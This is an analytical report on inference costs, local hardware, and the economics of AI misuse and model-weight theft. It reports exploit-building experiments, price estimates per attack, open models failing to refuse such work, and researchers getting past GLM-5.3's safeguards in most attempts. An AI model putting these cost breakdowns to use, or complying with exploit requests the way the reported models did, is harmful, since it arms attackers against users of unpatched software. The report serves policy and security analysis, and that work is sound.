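A much larger model can run on a gaming card if most of its weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes how the company Axel Labs ran a model with 748 billion weights on one RTX 4090 this way. Even at half a byte per weight, the computer needs 374 gigabytes of memory. The card also reads ordinary memory far more slowly than its own, so the method is poorly suited to jobs of millions of tokens.

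In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 takes 465 gigabytes in compressed form, so a model with the same abilities would have to fit into less than a tenth of the space. GLM-5.2 is an open model, and open models of any size already trail closed ones by about four months. The forecast therefore implies that gaming cards would be nearly two years behind the frontier, about twice Epoch AI's longest estimate for 2025.

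### Short questions and long jobs

Small models answer most ordinary questions well. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models on about a million single questions, half of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. At least one small model gave a good answer to 88.7% of the questions. An answer to a question from the ChatGPT conversations counted as good if another model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

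That figure assumes a user always picks the right small model for each question. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 71.4% across the four sets of questions, and Qwen3-14B averaged 60.0%. Gpt-oss-120b takes 63 gigabytes, so the person could run only Qwen3-14B. Even so, they could use it to answer a majority of everyday questions without paying a compute holder.

Agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, are a harder test, but small models have improved quickly on them. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a gaming card, solved 77.2% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 76.2% for a previous-generation model that has 397 billion weights and needs a server.

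Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Pro, against 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, a former Anthropic flagship, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*. The small model's lead is less meaningful than it looks, because Alibaba ran its own model with one set of tools and took Claude's score from Anthropic. Claude led by 78.2% to 73.0% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work in which both models used the same set-up. Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B, which is about the same size as Qwen's model, scored only 51.7%, so size alone is a poor guide to what a small model can do.

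The newest small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, does better still. Alibaba's published results cover 12 tests, including software engineering, office work and command-line jobs. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten of them and the much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six.

These scores don't show how the models perform on a home computer. Alibaba tested Qwen3.8-27B with a context window of 256,000 tokens, 32 times as long as Epoch AI assumed. On Epoch AI's assumptions, filling that window would need a KV cache of about 211 gigabytes. Newer models have smaller caches, but an agent on a gaming card will usually have to use a much shorter context and summarise or forget more. A 5-million-token job also takes the card or laptop a day or more, while Z.ai would process the same number of tokens with GLM-5.3, a far stronger model, for about $10. For long jobs, the reason to run a model locally is privacy or freedom from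 a host's rules, not cost.

### Chips and memory

AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. At 49% a year, a tenfold improvement takes 5.8 years. At 36% and 66%, the ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval, it takes 7.5 and 4.5 years.

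The estimate covers data-centre chips and uses their theoretical peak speed. Personal computers have improved more slowly in the ways that matter for running a model. Memory bandwidth in Apple's top laptops rose from 400 to 614 gigabytes a second between November 2023 and March 2026, or about 20% a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take more than 12 years.

Memory has also limited the production of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, as the bottlenecks in 2025. The few manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory also make the ordinary memory in personal computers, so demand from data centres can make home machines more expensive.

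Specialised chips give large operators more compute for their money. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 at the H100's 2025 price, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times and Google's TPU v6e 5.9 times. Google and Amazon design their chips for AI and use them mostly in their own data centres. The figures overstate the advantage of Google's and Amazon's chips, because Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI also calculated the figures from specifications rather than measuring a running model, and left out companies such as Groq and Cerebras, which build chips for fast inference.

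A company that makes its own chips can keep the saving. Google has begun to sell its chips directly to other companies, but most users can only rent them, at a price Google sets. Specialised hardware therefore favours compute holders at first, even if competition later brings rental prices down.

### Why better algorithms matter more than better chips

Better models have cut costs for weight holders more than better hardware has. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for less than a quarter of the yearly fall in cost that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

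The pattern is older than language models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for that task every nine months, while the price performance of chips doubled every two years.

Energy is a partial exception. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared local systems from 2023 and 2025 and found that correct answers per watt rose 5.3-fold, with 3.1-fold coming from better models and 1.7-fold from better chips. Correct answers per joule, which also accounts for how long an answer takes, rose 18-fold. Chips contributed 5.9-fold of that gain because newer ones finish much sooner. But electricity is such a small part of the cost of a local run that these gains barely change the comparison in dollars.

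Algorithmic gains also reach small actors more easily than hardware gains do. Once someone releases the weights of a better model, a person can download it and get the improvement on the computer they already own, whereas a better chip helps only those who buy or rent it.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown offer a simple way to work out who benefits when compute gets cheaper or more productive. In their model, an actor's performance p depends on its investment i:

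p = f(i)

Over time, better chips and algorithms bring higher performance for the same investment. Reaching a given level then costs less, so more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every actor can also do more with its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. A large investor reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it too, by which time the large investor has reached a better one.

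They wrote about the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to inference once everyone has the weights. The table shows how many runs each actor can afford before and after a tenfold fall in hardware cost, assuming it spends its whole budget and gets the full saving.

| Cost of one run | The person | The group | The large operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000, falling to $500 | 0 → 4 | 20 → 200 | 200,000 → 2 million |
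| $500,000, falling to $50,000 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 | 2,000 → 20,000 |
| $5 billion, falling to $500 million | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 2 |

The top two rows show the access effect for the person and the group. In the bottom row, the performance effect lets the operator run a job that was previously too expensive for anyone.

Suppose the tenfold fall meant that local hardware had ten times the memory and bandwidth for the same price. A $2,000 computer would then have 320 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. That is enough to run GLM-5.3 Flash, which needs about 190 gigabytes, but not GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A 34-hour job would take 3.4 hours. The operator could also buy ten times as many servers for the same money.

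How much this equalises the actors depends on what they need. Suppose a hypothetical score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and the person starts at 33, the group at 50 and the operator at 90. After the fall in cost, they score 43, 60 and 100. If a task needs 60 points, the group can now do it, whatever the operator scores. If the group and the operator compete directly, the operator is still 40 points ahead.

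The gap shrinks when scores have a ceiling. If the highest possible score is 100, a second tenfold fall takes the group to 70 and leaves the operator at 100, a gap of 30. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer has had little to gain since then. Cheap hardware therefore restores the equalising effect of open weights for tasks with a fixed threshold or a low ceiling, once a small actor can afford to reach the threshold.

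It doesn't do so in a race against a richer rival. Pilz and colleagues point to algorithmic trading, where a small advantage in speed can win a whole trade, and to lawsuits, where the aim is to beat the other side's argument.

The model also assumes constant budgets and equal improvements for everyone, and both assumptions understate the operator's lead. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others, and some design their own chips. If the operator's budget grows by 49% a year, it will be ten times as large by the time chips cost a tenth as much. The operator would then have 100,000 times the group's compute instead of 10,000 times.

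Even if chips get cheaper, small actors may not get cheaper compute in the short run, because a shortage like the one in early 2026 can raise rental prices. People who own a personal computer avoid these price swings, but its memory limits which models they can run until they replace it.

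## Judging misuse: which harmful uses need long and costly reasoning

Many harmful uses need only a fixed level of performance. A fraudster needs only a model that convinces the victim, even if other people have better ones. Expensive inference therefore holds criminals back only while the performance they need costs more than they can spend.

### How much inference a harm needs

Harmful uses differ in how many tokens they take and in whether the result is easy to check. Someone who wants expert advice on a dangerous pathogen may need a couple of hundred good answers. Someone trying to break into a computer system needs one success from a long search, and a program can test whether each attempt worked. A fraud gang repeats a cheap task, such as a conversation with a victim, as often as it can afford.

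The table gives the cost of one example of each at $2.00 per million tokens, Z.ai's average price for GLM-5.3. The token counts for advice and fraud are assumptions. The cost of the software attack comes from an experiment by Epoch AI.

| Use | Tokens | Cost | What a spending barrier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | 200 exchanges of 10,000 tokens | $4 | almost nothing, unless each answer needs far more reasoning |
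| One software attack | about 500 million | $1,000 | keeps out anyone who can't pay for one success |
| Fraud | 20,000 per victim | 4 cents per victim | reduces the number of victims |

If inference costs 4 cents per victim, a fraud that earns $1,000 per success covers that cost if it works once in 25,000 attempts. If convincing people took 100 times as much reasoning, the fraud would have to work once in 250 attempts, and a $2,000 budget would reach 500 victims instead of 50,000. Costs would not change for a gang that can succeed with short answers.

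### Biology: a few answers that are hard to check

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. An uplift trial measures this by giving some participants a model and others only ordinary search tools, then comparing how well they do. To show whether costly reasoning matters, a trial would also have to record how many tokens the successful participants used.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested whether several models would refuse sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. Publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the answers may have been wrong.

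Price is unlikely to be the obstacle, because even if each of the 200 exchanges needed 100 times as much reasoning, the person could pay the $400 bill. This is the case behind Ord's exception, that inference scaling lets more models reach a dangerous level when a few answers are enough. If a plan depends on ten answers and each has an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right 11% of the time. If longer reasoning raises each answer's chance to 95%, that figure rises to 60%.

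But longer reasoning doesn't supply facts the weights don't hold. As the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got smaller, their scores fell far more on science questions than on mathematics. Repeated attempts help only if someone can pick out the right answer, and a novice can't test biological advice without laboratory work, which takes skill, materials and time. A larger inference budget mostly produces more wrong answers if the model lacks the knowledge, so Ord's exception depends on a model that already has the knowledge but makes mistakes in using it.

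### What a software attack costs

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. It either works or fails, so an AI agent can keep trying without a person checking each attempt. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reports an experiment for Epoch AI that imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources.

GLM-5.3 was given only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It built working exploits for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in compute each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12. Firefox has 200 million users, and an attacker can reuse one exploit on anyone who hasn't updated, so the compute cost per victim is negligible.

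The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. The project would have used the group's whole annual budget, but each further attack would then have cost about 1% of it. The person could afford one or two attacks at $1,000, but not the preparation.

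Ament and colleagues also tried the same approach on Google's Chrome, spent about $100,000 and failed. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Even so, roughly the same total spending produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, so one estimate can't cover all browsers.

Earlier experiments with closed models had mixed results too. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known browser flaws into exploits. It succeeded twice, and only in a test environment that lacked some of the protections of real browsers. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes a hard task on a program at least ten times simpler than a browser's equivalent.

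| Experiment | Model | Compute | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan's hard task | GPT-5.2 | $50 for the successful run, about $150 with the parallel runs | 1 |
| Browser, weakened protections | Claude Opus 4.6 | about $4,000 | 2 |
| Firefox releases | GLM-5.3 | about $1,000 each, after preparation | 6 of 6 |
| Chrome | GLM-5.3 | about $100,000 | 0 |

Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. None of the companies whose services they used, including Z.ai, refused the work. Leicht had expected costly inference to push criminals towards a few providers with good defences, but in this experiment the providers' defences did not stop the work.

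Stricter providers would not have stopped the group either, because it could have run the model on a rented server. At Z.ai's average price, $1,000 buys about 500 million tokens. Lambda's eight-chip server could process that many in 19 hours at full load, for about $1,400 at Ornn's November rent. At 60% utilisation it would take 32 hours and cost $2,300, still within the 48-hour limit. The group would need some skill to set up the server, but no model provider would see its requests.

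### How far open models trail in hacking

Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October, and that closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

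CAISI combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and estimates every θ and δ from the models' successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so a model that solves half the tasks of some difficulty would trail one that solves 91% of them. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

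The next table gives CAISI's results on two of the tests. ExploitBench scores how far a model gets in building exploits for 41 known flaws, with a limit of 300 messages per task. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles, with a limit of 1 million tokens, and input tokens count toward it at a reduced rate. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders.

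| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI ran the closed models without the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers, so the scores show what the models' developers and approved users can do. The open model's lag is therefore a better measure of the defenders' head start than of the attackers' disadvantage. For an attacker who can't get past the filters, GLM-5.2 may be the best model available, because it may do more than a filtered model will agree to do.

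Filters do not stop all misuse. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the operations.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It reached the most serious level of exploit in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models reached it in 20 on average.

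GLM-5.3 followed a month later. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model.

### Whether more tokens let a weaker model catch up

Some of these evaluations can test Ord's exception because they report results at different budgets. AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before. Raising both sides' budgets therefore didn't narrow the lag. A weaker model can gain ground on a stronger one only when the stronger model has a smaller budget.

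Lower prices give the weaker model some room to make up for lower ability with more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, so the same money bought about 2.5 times as many attempts with GLM-5.2. A run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek's model still got less far in AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

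That simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17 and the leading closed models step 28.5. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or the ability to stay on course in a long task.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If a K3 run cost $85, a success would cost $850 on average, against about $121 for a closed model that succeeds seven times in ten. The group could easily pay either. This supports Ord's exception only weakly, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms.

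ExploitBench shows the opposite. K3 had no successes at the most serious level, so there was no success rate that repeated attempts could raise. A month later, GLM-5.3 did better through changes in its weights. Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3* reports that it more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests and that its cyber skills grew faster than the company expected.

Each token takes as much compute as it did with GLM-5.2, so in this case a free download raised the abilities of people with little compute by more than the extra tokens in AISI's test did.

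Larger token budgets help with long tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with 10 million tokens each, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, though some of that increase would have come from the second attempt alone. Ten million tokens cost about $50, so the group could afford the better result here too.

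### When defenders spend tokens too

The opposing argument is that large-scale attack and defence are both searches through the same code, and the side that can pay for more tokens will find more flaws first. Suppose that each dollar has the same small chance of finding a given flaw, whoever spends it. If the attacker spends A a month and the defender D, the attacker finds that flaw first with probability

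A / (A + D)

An attacker who spends $100,000 against a defender's $1 million has a 9% chance of finding a given flaw first. Against $1 billion, the chance is 0.01%.

However, an attacker needs only one flaw. If the program contains 20, the attacker with a tenth of the defender's budget has an 85% chance of finding at least one before the defender does. Against the $1 billion defender, the chance is still only 0.2%. Wealth therefore protects a company that can vastly outspend its attackers on a program with few flaws much more than it protects a hospital whose software has many.

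Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that selected defenders used early access to Mythos Preview, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. The defenders had 140 days between the announcement of Mythos in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August.

After finding a flaw, the defender still has to repair it and get the repair to users. In the Firefox experiment, the attacker needed only 12 to 48 hours, while users were still waiting for the repair. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream saw a real attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Experts told Axios that over the next two to three years, attackers would gain from automation before defenders did.

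Repairs also take people's time, which tokens don't replace. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, published on an Italian technology site, the developers of CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, ran a search that produced 759 crashes. People went through the results and confirmed nine new flaws. If each crash takes an hour to check at $100 an hour, the checking costs about $8,400 per confirmed flaw, more than the compute for eight of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks.

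The age of the software also matters. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to favour the defender of new software, since developers can search it for flaws before release. Many older devices have no security team, and some can't receive updates at all, so it makes no difference how much their makers could spend on inference.

Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can release them, and to release them faster. They make no claim about who gains overall. On their evidence, the richer side has the advantage in finding flaws, but a small attacker can still exploit the delay before users update.

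### The dispute over releasing weights

In August 2026 Z.ai put off publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out on 25 August, three days before the company's deadline, so the partners had less than two weeks, about a tenth of the head start Glasswing's members had.

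Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that critics replied that such protections are hard to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

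Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. None of these techniques worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks. By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

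American supporters of restrictions treat this as a national security problem. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls the threat serious and growing. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

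Opponents of restrictions argue that models are also useful for defence. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, answers that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

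Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defends an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert had seen little public evidence of new kinds of harm, and noted that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Lambert still largely held to the claim, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repair.

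Two months without a disaster is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, though successful intruders often stay hidden. It is weaker evidence about Mythos itself. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Epoch AI found that Mythos was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, so GLM-5.3 may not be an adequate stand-in for it.

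A ban on open releases by American companies would not affect GLM-5.3 or K3, because their developers are Chinese and people have already copied the weights. The US government has more control over the cloud companies that run these models, and could require them to screen requests. That might stop the person, who can't afford to rent a large server for long or to prepare an attack. It would probably not stop the group, which could do a $1,000 job on eight rented chips in a day or two, with no host to screen its requests.

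## Judging theft: what stolen weights are worth to a state and to a small group

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but running a closed model against its developer's wishes requires stealing the weights and then paying for the compute. Ord expected inference scaling to make such thefts much less appealing, because the thief still has to pay for compute, the largest cost. This is true for some thieves but not others.

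### What goes into the sum

The value of stolen weights to a thief is roughly

V = D + L + A − R

D is the development cost the thief avoids. L is the value of having the model some months early, and A is the value of using a model that nobody sells. R is the extra cost of running the stolen model instead of the thief's next-best choice. Every term depends on what the thief would have done without the theft, so D is zero for someone who would never have trained a model.

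Developers don't publish what their current models cost to train, and RAND's figure of $78 million for GPT-4 dates from 2024. The cost of xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, can be roughly estimated from its training compute. Ord puts its reinforcement learning at about 10²⁶ operations, and xAI reportedly used about as much again for pre-training, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁶. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), puts GPT-4 at a tenth of that, 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 would therefore have cost $780 million at GPT-4's cost per operation, or about $240 million if chips improved by 49% a year for three years. The calculations below assume $1 billion for a leading model of late 2026, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

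L can be estimated from how fast costs fall. Suppose the cost of a given result falls by a factor of r each year, and the stolen model is m months ahead of the thief's best alternative. On the day of the theft, each dollar of compute does k = r^(m/12) times as much work with the stolen model. This advantage shrinks as the alternatives improve, and it is gone after m months. Over the whole period the thief gets, on average, this much extra work:

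(k − 1) / ln k − 1

With a four-month lead, that is 32% if costs fall fivefold a year and 50% if they fall tenfold. With an eight-month lead, the figures are 79% and 137%. These figures are generous, because new top models are often expensive to run and prices fall mainly when cheaper models are released later. They also leave out results that no other model can reach at any price, which belong under A.

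### The sum for the group and for a state

The small group has its usual budget of $100,000 a year. The state is assumed to have $10 billion of compute a year, a little under half the rate at which Anthropic was spending in the second quarter of 2026. Both spend their whole budget on running the model.

Without the theft, the group would pay Z.ai $2.00 per million tokens for GLM-5.3. It can't give stolen weights to a public host, so it has to rent its own server, which costs $4.62 per million tokens for a model the size of GLM-5.3 at November's rents and 60% utilisation. The state would have trained a comparable model itself some months later, so the theft saves it the $1 billion. It can run the stolen model in its own data centres, at an assumed 20% more because the model was built for someone else's chips.

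| | Group, 4 months ahead | Group, 8 months ahead | State, 4 months ahead | State, 8 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost avoided (D) | $0 | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Lead (L) | $11,000 to $17,000 | $53,000 to $91,000 | $1.1 to $1.7 billion | $5.3 to $9.1 billion |
| Extra running cost (R) | $44,000 | $87,000 | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total without A | −$33,000 to −$27,000 | −$34,000 to +$4,000 | $1.4 to $2.0 billion | $5.0 to $8.8 billion |

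For everyday work, the group is better off buying tokens of an open model, even if it gets the stolen weights for free. The state gains more than a billion dollars even from a short lead. The difference comes mostly from scale, since L is proportional to the compute the thief can apply and the state has 100,000 times as much as the group.

The training cost matters less than one might expect. If training cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the stolen weights would be worth $9 billion more to the state but no more to the group.

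### What access adds

The table leaves out A because its value depends on the job. It could be large for a group that wants to break into a well-defended system. In the British and American institutes' tests, the leading closed models built the most serious kind of exploit and Kimi K3 never did. A run of 10 million tokens on a rented server costs about $46, so a group with the stolen weights of one of those closed models could make hundreds of attempts. This is Ord's exception for misuse. The loss of about $30,000 shown in the table would hardly deter a gang that expects to earn far more from one break-in.

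Inference scaling weakens this exception when the job is long. An attempt that takes a billion tokens costs $4,620, so the group can afford 21 attempts. A job like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would cost $2.2 million on rented chips, which the group can't pay with or without the weights.

A model's lead over open weights also depends on whether the developer has released it. An unreleased model can be further ahead than any product. With a twelve-month lead, even the small group would net $18,000 to $160,000 on ordinary work. But once a model is on sale, others compete with it and distill it, so the group would usually have a free alternative within months.

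For a Chinese thief, the relevant lead is the stolen model's lead over China's own models. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). By his estimate, the eight-month column is the better guide. Others told Axios that good benchmark scores didn't mean China had solved its shortage of compute.

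A state can also keep training the stolen model on its own problems or use it to produce training data for smaller models. A small group can afford only light fine-tuning. If a model is already sold commercially, a state can get some of the same gains by distilling it for a few million dollars, so an unreleased model is the more valuable target.

Thieves sometimes get access to a model without stealing its weights. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that members of an online forum had used Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders, through a contractor's account. Anthropic said there was no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. This kind of access is cheap because Anthropic pays for the compute, but Anthropic can end it at any time, which it can't do with a stolen copy of the weights.

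### Who could steal the weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes and defines five security levels, each of which should stop the corresponding class. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which classes could carry out each one.

The attacker classes in the table come from Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. The last column shows what an attacker could rent to run the model by spending the same budget again. It assumes 16 B200 chips, the fewest that would hold a model as large as K3, at November's price of $9.07 an hour each.

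| Attacker | Budget | Time and people | Same sum spent on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | $1,000 | several days | 7 hours |
| Professional hackers on a low-priority job | $10,000 | several weeks | 3 days |
| Crime syndicates, terrorists, insiders | $1 million | several months, about 10 people | 9 months |
| State agencies, ordinary operation | $10 million | a year, about 100 people | 8 years |
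| The most capable states, top priority | $1 billion | several years, about 1,000 people | about 790 years |

The group's $100,000 is far below a syndicate's budget. If a developer can stop ordinary professional hackers, the group would probably spend all its money trying to steal the weights and have nothing left for chips. The group is more likely to get them from an insider, or after another thief has published them. A top-priority state operation could cost up to $1 billion, but by the sums above, it would still pay for itself if it gained the state a four-month lead.

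In April 2025 Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic could stop professional hackers but not syndicates and insiders, partly because about 1,000 employees worked with the weights. Google's security was perhaps one level higher. Security has probably improved since then. Dean also polled professionals at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than others in their field.

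A thief can also steal the techniques behind a model, which are spread over code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five classes to these techniques and lists 44 ways to steal them, some of which need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. By Dean's figures, a month's most valuable secrets fit in about ten kilobytes, while the weights take two terabytes, 200 million times as much. Secrets also have no running cost of their own. A technique that makes inference cheaper becomes more valuable as developers spend more on inference, so these secrets become a better target for a state with its own models. The small group trains no models and has little use for them.

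### How the size of a model affects theft

Developers can limit how much data leaves the data centres that hold their weights, which protects large models better than small ones. Suppose a two-terabyte file would take 60 days to get out under such a limit. The table applies that limit to compressed versions of three open models, which stand in for closed models whose sizes are secret. The last two columns give the minimum number of B200 chips that can hold each model and how long $100,000 would rent them.

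| Model of this size | File | Time to leave | Chips needed | How long $100,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 190 GB | 6 days | 2 | 230 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 465 GB | 14 days | 4 | 115 days |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 47 days | 16 | 29 days |

A larger model takes longer to transfer, which gives the developer more time to notice the theft. It also needs more chips to run, so it is harder for a small group to use. The number of chips hardly matters to a state with data centres, so against a state, the model's size protects the weights only during the transfer.

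In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd expected smaller models that are easier to steal but costlier to use. That makes theft cheaper for everyone but raises R mainly for those who lack chips, so smaller models shift the risk towards states. Dean's forecast implies the opposite until early 2027, because it assumes that leading models keep growing and so become harder to steal.

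### The theft in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China steals model weights from OpenBrain, a fictional American company with more compute than China has. DeepCent, OpenBrain's fictional Chinese rival, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence believes it may get only one chance to take the weights, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so it has to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. It waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

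DeepCent has to get Agent-2 running efficiently before training it further. By August it is two months behind instead of six, with help from a spy who passes on newer secrets. But China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Its AI systems speed up research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's. At those rates, the gap would grow from two months to almost four within three months.

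Russia tries to steal the same model and fails. Its spies collect algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use to a country without a large AI project. The Americans detect China's theft, retaliate with cyberattacks and lock down their data centres, and by August DeepCent has to rely on training its own models.

The story fits the argument that chips limit what a thief can do with weights, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the compute shares and the effect of compute on research speed. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and have since moved their forecasts for the main events later. The story adds the points that stolen weights lose value quickly when the victim is improving fast, and that a thief may not get a second copy.

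### Two incidents in October 2026

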